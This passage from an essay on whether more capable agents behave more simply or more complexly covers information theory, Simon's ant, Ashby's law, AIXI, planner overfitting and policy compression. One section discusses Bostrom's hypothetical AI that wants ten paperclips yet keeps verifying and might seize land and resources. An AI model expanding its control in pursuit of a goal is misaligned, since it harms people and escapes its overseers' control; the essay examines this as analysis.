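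The button shows that the activity is not part of the agent's goal, but real agents have no such button. Tyler also has a point about any particular conquest. The phrase "a civilisation that conquers galaxies" is short because it covers many possible histories. A description of one of them would have to specify which stars had useful planets, which routes the ships took and who lived along them.

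These extra bits come from the surroundings, since a galaxy contains a lot of information. The proof's term for the set of outcomes includes them, because the outcomes an agent can reach depend on where it starts. One line of code describes the whole set for the flags, but a real agent's set may take far more information to describe than its goal does.

Much of the complexity might also be temporary. If the agent succeeded completely, the finished universe could be nearly uniform, even though filling it had involved extremely varied behaviour.

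### The complexity of a record of actions

The proof about outcomes has a counterpart for behaviour. Suppose that nothing in the agent or its world happens by chance. A program can then simulate both from the beginning, print each action and stop after a given number of steps. The record of the agent's actions is therefore no more complex than the agent, the world and the elapsed time together:

K(actions) ≤ K(agent) + K(world) + K(time) + c.

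The term for the world includes its starting state. The term for time is usually tiny. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so specifying the second at which the simulation should stop takes only about 32 bits. The record of the century therefore contains almost no information that was not already in the agent and its surroundings at the start, however busy the agent is and however bizarre its actions look.

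A short goal doesn't by itself make this limit low. The agent also needs a way to pursue it, and a fast method may depend on a lot of stored knowledge. The surroundings may contain still more information.

A simple rule can produce complex behaviour when it responds to random events. Suppose a light either comes on or stays off at random once a second, and an agent presses a button whenever it comes on. This rule fits in one line of code, but after 1,000 seconds the record of presses is a string of 1,000 random bits, which almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records and fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one record in 1,024 has a program that short. Arbital uses the same kind of counting argument to cast doubt on attempts to reduce all human values to one simple principle.

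An agent that never presses the button also has a one-line rule, but a few words describe its whole record. It is about as simple as the copying agent, but its actions don't depend on the light, so its policy complexity is zero, while the copying agent's is one bit per second. A record can look random without being complex, as the padlock codes from the secret cipher did, and as the record of an agent that pressed the button according to the binary digits of pi would.

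If the goal is to match the light, the copying agent succeeds every time and the idle agent about half the time. Achieving this simple goal therefore requires complex behaviour. Greater intelligence would not change this if the light were truly random. If the light followed a hidden rule, a more intelligent agent might discover the rule and predict the light, but would still have to press the button at the same moments.

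### An ant on a beach

Herbert Simon made a similar point about behaviour in nature. *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) describes an ant walking home across a beach. It climbs a steep little dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Drawn on paper, its path is irregular and hard to describe. A friend who saw the drawing without a label might take it for the track of a skier, or of a boat sailing upwind among islands.

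Simon argues that when an ant crosses a beach, the complexity of its path comes from the beach's surface rather than from the ant. An ant-sized robot with a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round anything it can't cross, might take a very similar path. Simon's hypothesis is that an ant's behaviour looks complex mainly because its environment is complex, and he thinks the same is true of people.

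The ant's path is also crooked because the ant can't see far. It deals with each obstacle only when it reaches it, so it can easily get caught in long detours. An ant with a map of the beach could avoid them. Its path would still bend around obstacles, but only where that got it home sooner, and anyone with the same map could work out the path just by knowing that the ant was taking the quickest way home. In this case, greater intelligence would remove only the complexity that comes from the ant's ignorance of the beach.

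Simon's work on puzzles shows something like this in human thought. In the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit, and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits. Someone who assigns them one letter at a time from the right, and drops each attempt at the first contradiction, has only 68 branches to examine.

A better method is to start with the columns that most narrow the possible digits. The second column from the left has O + E = O, which is possible only if E is 0 or 9. The solver already knows from the right-hand column that T is 0, so E must be 9. Working this way requires almost no trial and error. All three methods reach the same answer, but this one takes the fewest steps, and the structure of the puzzle determines nearly all of them.

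Simon concludes that a well-adapted thinker's behaviour mostly reflects its environment and goals, and reveals only a few limits of the machinery it thinks with. If so, people who watch a very capable agent might learn a lot about the problem it is solving but little about how it thinks.

Two restrictions make the hypothesis easier to accept. Simon applies it only to human thinking, although he believes that it holds for the whole person, and he counts a person's memory as part of the environment. A doctor's years of training are therefore part of the environment in which the doctor thinks. Whether we can call the doctor simple depends on where we draw this line, but the limit on a record of actions does not, because it adds the agent and the world together.

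Weizenbaum (1975), responding to an earlier edition of the book, used the ant as an example of how science deliberately distorts reality and then accepts the distortion as a complete account. This charge seems too strong, because Simon says that ants are plainly complex at the level of cells and molecules. He claims only that these details may not matter much for how an ant crosses a beach, which anyone could test by building the robot.

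### How varied does an agent's behaviour have to be?

Simon's ant only has to get home, but many agents have to keep something constant while their surroundings change. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how much their behaviour must vary to do this. *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, his textbook on control and communication, gives the example of a driver on a winding lane who keeps turning the steering wheel, so that the distance between the car and the verge hardly changes. A searchlight following an aircraft also swings through a wide range of angles to the ground, while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero.

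Ashby explains the general principle with a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, representing disturbances in the world, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Suppose no outcome appears twice in any column. If the regulator always picks the same column, every row leads to a different outcome. To get the same outcome from another row, the regulator has to use a different column. With three columns, it can get the same outcome from at most three rows, so nine rows must lead to at least three different outcomes.

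Ashby calls this the law of requisite variety, because only variety in the regulator's moves can reduce the variety that the disturbances would otherwise cause. He also proves a version in bits. Let H(D) be the uncertainty about the disturbance, H(E) the uncertainty about the outcome, and I(D;A) the mutual information between the disturbance and the agent's action, which is the agent's policy complexity. Suppose also that, for someone who knows the action, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Then

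H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;A).

The proof starts from the joint uncertainty about the disturbance and the action, which is H(D) + H(A) − I(D;A), where H(A) is the uncertainty about the action. By the supposition, the joint uncertainty about the outcome and the action is at least as large, and it can't be more than H(E) + H(A). So H(D) + H(A) − I(D;A) ≤ H(E) + H(A), and subtracting H(A) from both sides gives the inequality. An agent therefore needs at least one bit of policy complexity for every bit of uncertainty it removes from the outcome.

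This is why dialling the right padlock code on the first try every time takes so much policy complexity. Using bolt cutters takes almost none, but this doesn't contradict Ashby's law. The law's supposition doesn't hold in this case, because someone who knows that the person will cut the shackle can be sure that the padlock will open.

Ashby makes the same point in an exercise about a butler who doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. One guest drinks only sherry or wine, another drinks only gin or brandy, and the third drinks only red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler can manage with just sherry and gin, because sherry suits two of the guests.

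Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a buffering term to the law. Buffering is any reduction in variety that happens without a matching response from the agent. Its example is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons. The bacterium can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, but these two actions are normally enough for it to cope with quite a complex environment.

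Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good designs for controllers. Ashby would partly agree, since he says the law owes nothing to experiment. The law is a theorem about tables, and whether a particular problem has the kind of table it assumes is an empirical question. An intelligent agent may be better at finding an action that works against many disturbances at once. If it finds one, it can act more simply than a less intelligent agent with the same goal, but if no such action exists, it has to vary its actions more than a less successful agent does.

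### A limited goal that never ends

A simple, easily achieved goal can still lead to endless activity. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to the passage, uses a version with only ten. Even after making them, the AI could keep checking forever, because it can never be completely certain that it hasn't miscounted or that its memories of making them are real.

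Suppose an AI's only goal is to make ten paperclips, with success worth 1 and failure worth 0, and it puts the probability that it has succeeded at 99.9%. If it stops, the expected value is 0.999. If another count would raise the probability to 99.9999%, the expected value of counting again is 0.999999. The gain is less than a thousandth, but the AI has no other goal for the recount to interfere with. The same reasoning applies to better measuring instruments, to guards and backups for the paperclips, and to the factories and power stations needed to make all of these. The AI might therefore take over a great deal of land and material.

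Whether this behaviour is complex depends on how complexity is measured. Counting ten paperclips for ever takes endless steps, but a short loop can describe them all. Building instruments all over a planet would take a much longer description, because the agent would have to adapt its work to the planet's geography and inhabitants.

The argument works only if each further action makes success more likely. If people might resist the AI's expansion and destroy the paperclips in the fight, expanding could be worse than stopping. The argument also depends on the goal having no deadline. An AI that wanted ten paperclips to exist at noon would gain nothing from a recount at one o'clock, although it might do a lot of checking beforehand. *Superintelligence 12* makes the related point that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve give an agent less reason to build infrastructure.

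Bostrom's AI also differs from people in caring about only one thing. People stop counting partly because they have other things to do. One member of the reading group went further and argued that people don't look for the best possible option. They "satisfice", Simon's term for choosing something good enough and moving on to the next problem.

An AI could satisfice too, for example by stopping once it was 95% sure it had made the ten paperclips. It would then have no reason to keep counting for ever, but it might still choose an elaborate plan. Covering a planet with measuring instruments would also make it at least 95% sure, and an AI that only requires a plan to be good enough has no reason to prefer a single careful count.

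## When does a capable agent have reason to choose the simpler plan?

An agent that accepts any plan with a high enough chance of success needs some further reason to choose a short one. Occam's razor doesn't supply that reason, because it is the principle that the simplest adequate explanation is the best, and an agent can hold simple beliefs about the world while following a very complicated plan. Many people still expect intelligence to lead to short plans because they associate intelligent thought with the razor.

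### Occam's razor for beliefs

*Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), a survey of programs that learn logical rules from examples, distinguishes two versions of Occam's razor. Under the first, if two hypotheses would predict new cases equally well, the simpler is preferable because simplicity is desirable in itself. Under the second, if two hypotheses fit the known cases equally well, the simpler is preferable because it will probably make fewer mistakes on new ones. An agent that cares only about results has a reason to use the razor only if doing so leads to fewer mistakes.

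The usual argument for choosing the simpler plan is that short hypotheses are scarce. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, at most 2ᵏ hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer in a suitable code. Suppose a rule has to predict 20 yes-or-no results. A worthless rule, with an even chance of getting each one right, gets all 20 right about one time in a million. At most 1,024 rules have ten bits or fewer, so the chance that any worthless one among them fits all the results is less than one in a thousand. There can be a billion rules of up to 30 bits, and about a thousand worthless ones would fit by luck.

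This argument doesn't assume that the world is simple, or show that an agent should act as if the simplest hypothesis were true. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the relevance of Occam's razor to decision making "obscure". *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that discussions of the razor rarely ask whether choosing a single hypothesis for its simplicity leads to good decisions.

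The argument applies even less to plans whose effects the agent already knows. If the agent knows exactly what two plans will do and the longer one does better, the scarcity of short plans is no reason to choose the shorter one.

### What AIXI prefers

AIXI, the ideal agent that no real computer could run, shows the difference clearly. Its inventor, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, describes it in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009). AIXI lives for m cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. It chooses each action by the rule

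aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over.

The rule is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that could be running the world. Given AIXI's actions, it would produce everything AIXI has perceived so far, followed by one possible future. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), and its weight halves with every extra bit, so a 13-bit program has an eighth of the weight of a 10-bit one. AIXI uses these weights to average total future reward over all the futures it might perceive. It then takes the action with the highest average, assuming it will choose its later actions the same way.

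AIXI's penalty for length applies only to programs that describe the world, not to long or irregular series of actions. If a million different actions would bring an average reward of 1.01 and a single action would bring 1, AIXI would carry out all million. If the rewards were equal, the rule wouldn't favour either option. A simple world can still require a long plan. The rules of chess fit on a page, but beating a good player can take dozens of moves.

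AIXI avoids waste when waste reduces its reward, as it would if the reward depended on how much fuel was left. It never tries to compute less, because Hutter's theory mostly leaves out computation time.

Anyone who wants an agent to prefer simple plans for their own sake therefore has to build the preference in. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (Stefansson and Johansson, 2021) does this by subtracting from the total reward a penalty equal to the description complexity of the actions multiplied by a number β. If β is positive but small enough, the penalty only breaks ties, so the agent picks the simplest of the plans that earn the most. A larger β makes the agent give up some reward for simplicity.

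### Is simplicity what makes a belief reliable?

Some researchers doubt that an intelligent agent should favour simplicity even in its beliefs. Michael Timothy Bennett argues in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023) that a learner should look for the hypothesis that fits its observations while ruling out as little as possible. He calls this property **weakness** and measures it by counting the possibilities a hypothesis allows. The hypothesis "All things are blue crabs" is short but extremely strong, because it rules out almost everything.

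Bennett gives a small example in which the two standards lead to different choices. A language has six possible complete descriptions, each a set of letters, and the learner knows that two of them are correct. The rule "contains z" is one letter long and allows only those two. The rule "contains j and k" is twice as long and allows the same two, plus two more that apply to situations the learner hasn't met. Both rules fit the known cases, but the longer one is weaker, so it still works if one of the extra descriptions turns out to be correct in a new situation.

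Bennett proves that the weakest rule has the best chance of working on a wider task if all tasks are equally likely. Each extra possibility a rule allows outside the known cases doubles the number of tasks it would fit. He accepts that another standard for choosing rules could do better on a selected set of tasks. This concession matters because the tasks agents meet in practice are probably nothing like a random sample of all conceivable ones.

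Bennett also compared the two standards on binary arithmetic with four bits of input and four of output, which allows only 16 possible sums. After seeing 14 of them, the weakest rule got the whole addition table right in 68% of trials and the shortest rule in 24%. After six, they succeeded in 11% and 10%. Overall, the weakest rule succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often, but the fivefold advantage comes from multiplication with six examples, where the rates were only 5% and 1%. The experiment supports the proof on very small problems but doesn't show how either standard would do on large ones.

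If Bennett is right, we need to explain why simple theories so often do well. In his later work, he thinks that weakness makes a hypothesis reliable, and that weak hypotheses usually have short descriptions because people and natural selection favour languages that express versatile ideas briefly. "Bring a tool", for example, is both shorter and weaker than "Bring the red bolt cutters from the top shelf." He compares simplicity to a ride in an ambulance. People who travel by ambulance die more often than others, but only because bad injuries cause both the ride and the death.

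*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) adds that a learner can pursue simplicity and weakness together. The two can still favour different plans. "Take the bridge or the ferry" is longer than "take the bridge", but it is weaker because it commits the traveller to less, and it still works when the bridge is closed. An agent that followed Bennett's principle would commit itself only to what its goal required, which might take a longer plan.

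### Every step can fail

The most familiar practical reason to keep a plan short is that each step might go wrong. If every step has a 95% chance of success and all must succeed, a five-step plan works 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and a 20-step plan 36% (0.95²⁰). The longer plan would have to achieve more than twice as much to be worth choosing.

Greater skill weakens this reason. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, a 20-step plan succeeds 98% of the time and a five-step plan 99.5% of the time, so the longer plan only has to achieve about 1.5% more to be the better choice. An agent this reliable could carry out 256 steps with the same chance of success as the less reliable agent has with five. If more intelligent agents make fewer mistakes, they can sensibly choose long plans that would be too risky for less reliable agents.

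Adding steps makes a plan less reliable only when the plan depends on them, so a longer plan can even be more reliable. Suppose the agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time prepares an independent backup for each of its 20 steps. A step now fails only if the original and the backup both fail, which happens once in 400 times (0.05 × 0.05). The whole plan, with up to 40 steps, then succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 77% for a plan of five steps without backups.

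Five steps with backups would do even better, succeeding nearly 99% of the time, so an agent that could achieve the same thing in five steps would have no reason to use 20. The backups also have to be independent. If one failure in five disables the backup as well, perhaps because both need the same power supply, the 20-step plan succeeds only 79% of the time, which is hardly better than five steps without backups.

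### The cost of acting and thinking

Steps also use up time, money and materials. This gives an agent a reason to choose the plan that uses the fewest resources, which may not be the shortest. An office worker who takes ten minutes to fill in a form could spend two hours writing a program that fills one in within ten seconds. The program saves time overall from the 13th form onward. A capable agent that expects to face many similar problems may therefore start with elaborate preparations. But an agent has this reason to save resources only if it has a better use for them, and Bostrom's AI that wants a few paperclips and nothing else has none.

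An agent may also prefer a simpler plan because it requires less attention. In *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021), agents lose reward for each bit of information they use that they couldn't have predicted, so they learn to stay in predictable situations. On a crowded road, such an agent would keep a larger distance from the car in front and wouldn't overtake, because overtaking may save time but requires watching the other cars closely. The researchers had to add this penalty, as Stefansson and Johansson did with theirs, because standard reinforcement learning doesn't include one. An agent that could process information with almost no effort would have less reason to drive this way.

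Planning many steps ahead also takes a lot of computation, so programmers often make an agent look only a few steps ahead, as Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues note in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. Such an agent may miss a longer plan that would have worked better.

But a simple plan can be harder to find than a complicated one. People solving a Rubik's cube, for example, take long routes because the shortest ones are too hard for them to work out. Stefansson and Johansson ran into a similar difficulty. Planners often work backwards from the last step, adding up the value of each step. This method can't find the plan with the shortest description, because the complexity of a series of actions isn't the sum of the complexities of its actions. An extra action may even make the series easier to describe by completing a pattern. One of Stefansson and Johansson's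 programs therefore finds all the actions that could belong to a best plan, then searches their combinations for a simple one. It works for plans of moderate length but becomes impractical for long ones.

The time and computation that planning takes can push an agent toward either simpler or more complex plans. An agent in a hurry may take the first plan that works, even if it's roundabout, while one with more computing power can look for a shortcut. The more powerful agent can also consider elaborate plans that a slower one wouldn't have time to examine.

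### Plans that exploit the planner's mistakes

An agent that learns how the world works from limited data has another reason to choose a simpler plan, because such a plan can require fewer estimates. For example, the standard mathematical approach to dividing money among several assets chooses the mix with the best balance of expected return and risk. For 25 assets, it requires estimates of 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, which measure how each pair of assets moves together. An investor who puts the same amount in every asset needs none of these 350 estimates.

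DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 models, several of them designed to reduce estimation errors, on seven datasets. None of the models was consistently better than equal shares. They calculated that the standard approach would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do better with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

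*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024), a replication with data up to 2023, shows how large the problem can be. It measures returns by the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above that of a safe investment by its volatility. For one set of US industries, the standard approach scored 0.55 when the same data were used to choose the mix and to judge it. When each month's mix was chosen using the previous ten years of data, the standard approach scored only 0.06, while equal shares scored 0.22. Most of the 0.55 came from fitting the mix to chance patterns in past data.

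The result was different on a larger set of assets, most of them groups of stocks sorted by company size and valuation, where the standard approach scored 0.42 and equal shares scored 0.19. More strategies beat equal shares than in the original study, which Gelmini and Uberti attribute to more volatile markets. But no strategy did so on every dataset and every measure. Equal shares are a good choice when an investor doesn't know which elaborate strategy to trust.

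In AI research, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the name **planner overfitting** for plans that exploit errors in an agent's model of the world. They suppose that the agent may choose only from a restricted set of plans and takes the one that its model rates highest. They prove that

loss ≤ (value lost through the restriction) + 2 × (largest error in the model's rating of an allowed plan).

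The loss is how far the agent falls short of the best plan in the real world. Allowing more plans can only reduce the loss from the restriction, but it can only increase the largest estimation error. The maximum likely size of that error grows with the number of allowed plans and shrinks as the agent collects more data. This is the scarcity argument applied to plans, since a bad plan is less likely to look good by luck when there are fewer candidates.

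Suppose all of an agent's plans are worth 100 points, but its ratings contain random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The top rating will average about 115 among ten plans and about 132 among a thousand. The longer search doesn't find a better plan, but it makes the agent overestimate the one it chooses by more. There are also far more long plans than short ones, so a wide search among plans of every length will tend to pick a long one even if length brings no benefit. Occam's razor applies to plans in this situation because the agent's choice depends on a guess about the world.

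One way to restrict an agent is to give distant rewards less weight in its planning. Jiang and colleagues show that this reduces the number of policies that could be best under some model of the world. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies that assign one fixed action to each state. If an agent knows the rewards and considers only the immediate one, a single policy is best whatever it believes about where its actions lead, but an agent that looks far ahead may have to choose among hundreds.

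Arumugam and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jiang's team on random worlds of this size. The agents learned where actions led from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short trial runs, and the researchers generated a thousand datasets for each number of runs. Agents that looked a moderate distance ahead did best, and the best distance increased with the number of runs. Adding random actions during planning gave almost the same pattern, since a plan that has to work despite random actions can't rely on fine details of the model. *POMRL* (2022) also finds that the best distance increases with more data. Better knowledge of the world therefore weakens this reason for simple plans too.

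A model can also go wrong when it bases each prediction on the previous one. *HaM-World* (2026), which tests a planner for simulated control tasks, finds that looking further ahead isn't always better, because errors build up and planning takes longer. The planner normally plans only six steps ahead, takes the first step, and then plans again from what it observes. Such an agent can behave in a complicated way over a long period without ever making a complicated plan.

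Greater intelligence has two opposite effects. Better predictions reduce the errors that make a plan look better than it is, while a better search is more likely to find plans that are still overrated because of the remaining errors. An agent that improved only at searching would have more reason to restrict itself. An agent could also allow for its errors directly, for example by trusting a high rating less when it has considered many plans. AIXI does something similar by averaging over every program that fits its experience rather than relying on a single model.

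Shortness alone is no protection. "Put everything into last year's best-performing share" is a very short plan and a good example of overfitting.

### Habits left by training

All these reasons depend on the agent's circumstances. An AI system might also use simple or familiar plans because of how developers trained it, whether or not it has a reason to.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching a new task to a model that has already had general training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a seven-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. Both methods could reach similar performance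 on the new task, but reinforcement learning did much less damage to the model's older skills.

They explain this by reinforcement learning's tendency to find a solution close to the original model. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ. Suppose a model is asked for an even number and at first answers "2" 40% of the time, "4" 20% and "3" 40%. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the others in proportion, the model will answer "2" two-thirds of the time and "4" one-third, which is 0.74 bits from where it started. Supervised training on a list of answers that are all "4" would also make it right every time, but would move it 2.32 bits.

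Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where each answer is either right or wrong, reinforcement learning reaches the perfect solution closest to the original model. The proof requires the available policies to form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two is also available, which isn't generally true of neural networks. Their experiments still support the idea in real models. The rewards depended only on success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, but the models moved less than they did under supervised training. Models stayed close to the original under two methods that trained on their own answers, but not under two that used answers from elsewhere. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also traces the effect to training on the model's own outputs.

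Researchers disagree about how well this closeness preserves older skills. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models on a series of recent and varied tasks, including navigation, geometry and reading financial charts. Reinforcement learning still caused serious forgetting. They point out that a model can stay close to its old behaviour on a new task while changing a great deal on earlier ones. Closeness on the new task therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its older skills, but this doesn't contradict the finding that reinforcement learning stays relatively close on that task.

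A solution can be close to the starting model without being simple, despite the name *RL's Razor*. If a model already solves problems in a roundabout way, training that rewards only correct answers may not change that, because correct roundabout answers still earn full reward. If it starts with short answers, it may keep those. Either habit could look like a considered preference to someone who saw only the trained model.

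One way to tell whether an agent keeps its plans short for good reason or out of habit would be to change the circumstances and see whether its plans change. If it chose short plans because steps often fail, it should accept longer ones when the steps become reliable or backups become easy to arrange. If it knows about the change and still uses short plans when longer ones would clearly do better, habit is the more likely explanation.

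## Does greater capability require more complex behaviour, or only a more complex mind?

A more capable agent can take more of its circumstances into account, which makes its behaviour more complex, but only up to a point that depends on the task.

### Behaviour under a limit

The theory of **policy compression** treats an agent as a communication channel that takes in situations and puts out actions. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, define policy complexity, the mutual information between situations and actions, as

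I(S;A) = Σ(s) P(s) Σ(a) π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / P(a)].

P(s) is how often situation s occurs, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in that situation, and P(a) is how often it takes action a overall. Policy complexity is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. If an agent behaves the same way in every situation, π(a|s) equals P(a), so every logarithm is zero and the policy complexity is zero.

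Memory, attention and time limit how many bits the channel can carry. An agent with a limited capacity earns the most reward by choosing its actions with probabilities

π(a|s) ∝ exp[βQ(s,a) + log P(a)],

where ∝ means "proportional to", the logarithm is now a natural one, and Q(s,a) is the reward to expect from action a in situation s. The number β grows with the agent's capacity. When β is zero, the agent ignores the situation and follows its overall habits. When β is large, the reward decides almost everything. Since P(a) itself depends on the policy, a computer usually finds the answer by starting with a guess, working out the policy and P(a) in turn, and repeating until neither changes. The highest reward for each level of capacity gives the **reward-complexity curve**.

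Suppose a worker sorts red, blue and green parcels, which arrive equally often. Red and blue parcels belong in the left bin and green ones in the right bin. Each correctly sorted parcel earns a point. A worker who puts every parcel in the left bin gets two-thirds of the points without looking at any of the parcels. To get every point, the worker has to use the left bin for the two-thirds of parcels that are red or blue and the right bin for the third that are green. This requires (2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 0.918 bits of information about each parcel's colour.

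| Capacity in bits | Parcels sorted correctly | Red and blue correct | Green correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 93% | 53% |
| 0.45 | 90% | 96% | 79% |
| 0.918 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 0.45 bits, β is about 2.2, so exp(β) is 9. This worker throws 71% of all parcels left and 29% right. For a green parcel, the left bin has a weight of 0.71 and the right bin has a weight of 0.29 × 9 ≈ 2.6, so the worker correctly throws it right 79% of the time. Most of the worker's mistakes are green parcels thrown left, into the bin the worker uses more often.

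The first half of the capacity raises the score from 67% to 90%, and the second half adds only the last 10 percentage points. Capacity beyond 0.918 bits adds nothing, because the worker already knows everything about each parcel that matters for sorting it. This limit on useful complexity depends on the task. If each colour had its own bin, ignoring the colours would earn only a third of the points, and a perfect score would take log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

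A worker with spare capacity could still exceed the ceiling, but would gain nothing on this task. If there were two left bins and either would do, the worker might always put red parcels in one and blue parcels in the other. That policy has a complexity of 1.585 bits and earns the same score.

### People, mice and simulated agents

Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people recruited online. The participants saw one of three pictures at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each. They normally had two seconds to respond.

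One of the three tasks had almost the same structure as the parcels, since two pictures shared a best key and the third had its own. People did it once with the usual two seconds and once with one second. Under time pressure, policy complexity and earnings both fell, each with a standardised effect size of about 0.5. People also pressed the shared key more often for the third picture, as the theory predicts, but they didn't press the third picture's key significantly more often for the other two. An ordinary reinforcement learning model, which has no penalty for complexity, doesn't predict this pattern.

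In another task, one key was correct for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second correct key. Someone who pressed only the shared key would earn the full reward with a policy complexity of zero. People earned more and used simpler policies in this task than in a version where each picture had its own key. When a picture had two correct keys, they preferred the shared one.

The remaining task showed one picture three times as often as each of the others. People earned more than when all the pictures were equally common, but their policy complexity did not change significantly. When they made mistakes on the rarer pictures, they slightly favoured the common picture's key. The higher earnings are weaker evidence for the theory than the pattern of mistakes, because people also had three times as much practice with the common picture.

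Most people earned less than the best possible reward for the complexity of their policies, so limited capacity can't explain all their mistakes. Lai and Gershman also couldn't tell whether a person's policy was simple because of a fixed limit or because the person chose not to make more effort. They mention evidence that people may not always prefer simplicity, since in some games without an explicit reward people seem to seek complex policies, perhaps because these give them more control.

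Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, used a harder task with six pictures and seven keys. Each picture had its own best key, which earned 1 point for that picture and lost 0.18 for any other. The seventh key always earned 0.2, so someone could ignore the pictures and still earn 0.2 points a turn. A perfect score required log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. The deadline was half a second, one second or two seconds, and people lost a point if they missed it. Liu and Gershman recruited 101 people and analysed the results of 75, after excluding those who missed too many deadlines.

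When people had more time, their policies became more complex, they used more of the keys, pressed the safe key less, and earned more. People who had been more accurate in practice used more complex policies in the test (correlation 0.79). So below the ceiling, more capable people behaved in more complex ways.

A group of 13 people pressed six or seven different keys, but their choices had little to do with the picture, so their policy complexity was low. They earned less than they would have by pressing the safe key every time. Liu and Gershman suspect that these people did not know well how much each key was worth. An observer who judged complexity by the variety of someone's actions would have ranked them above people who used fewer keys well.

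The theory also fits some animal behaviour. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* (Gershman and Lak, 2024) analysed 55 sessions in which five mice turned a wheel to report whether a pattern was on the left or right of a screen. The mice's rewards were close to the best possible for their policy complexity, and the median shortfall was 3.1%. Their dopamine neurons also responded less to a reward when the action that earned it was more specific to the situation. This could be how a brain learns to avoid complex policies, though the evidence is a correlation in a small number of animals.

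In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) trained simulated agents to cross two small grids, one with holes in the ice and the other with a cliff along its edge. The agents lost reward for policy complexity. On the cliff grid, they also lost 100 points for falling off and one point for each step. Agents with a smaller penalty for complexity learned policies that depended more on where they were, and they earned more reward. Agents with a larger penalty mostly repeated common moves, but they still chose more carefully beside the holes and the cliff, where a mistake would lose them a lot of reward.

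Wu and Sims then gave the agents 20 versions of each grid in sequence, each with different hazards, and 100 attempts at each version. Agents with little or no penalty lost the most reward immediately after each change, because they had adapted closely to the old hazards, but they earned the most by the end of each version. A strong penalty reduced the initial loss, but the final reward fell steadily as the penalty grew. Some agents with strong penalties improved immediately after a change, probably because they learned so slowly that they were still improving from the previous version.

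Which agent does better should therefore depend on how long its circumstances last. A crude policy may be better if the hazards change every few attempts, while a detailed one will be worth the effort of learning if they stay the same for years. An agent that can relearn quickly loses less from each change, so it has less reason to keep its policy crude. These results come from two tiny worlds, and Wu and Sims did not fit their model to human data.

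### Some tasks have low ceilings

A complex environment does not always require a complex policy. In *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, Hernández-Orallo (2013) proposes judging a task's difficulty by the policies that do well in it. If many simple policies earn high rewards, the task is easy, however complex the environment is. A railway station at rush hour is complicated, but someone who wants to leave may only have to follow the exit signs. Conversely, a few simple rules can create a problem whose good solutions are complex. Hernández-Orallo measures the description complexity of the policies, not how much they depend on the situation.

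Ashby's law sets a minimum complexity of behaviour for agents that have to cancel out disturbances, but for most tasks nobody can tell from the problem's description how much complexity could be useful. In standard linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, a single controller steers a system that responds in proportion to its commands, the noise follows a bell curve, and the penalties are the squares of errors and efforts. The best policy is linear, so if the system seems to be twice as far off course, the controller makes twice the correction. Even a more capable controller can't improve on this rule.

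In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published a problem that looks just as simple but has two controllers. The first controller observes a random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, and can shift it for a penalty of k² times the square of the shift. The second controller observes the shifted number with random noise of standard deviation 1 added. It has to estimate the shifted number, and its penalty is the square of its error.

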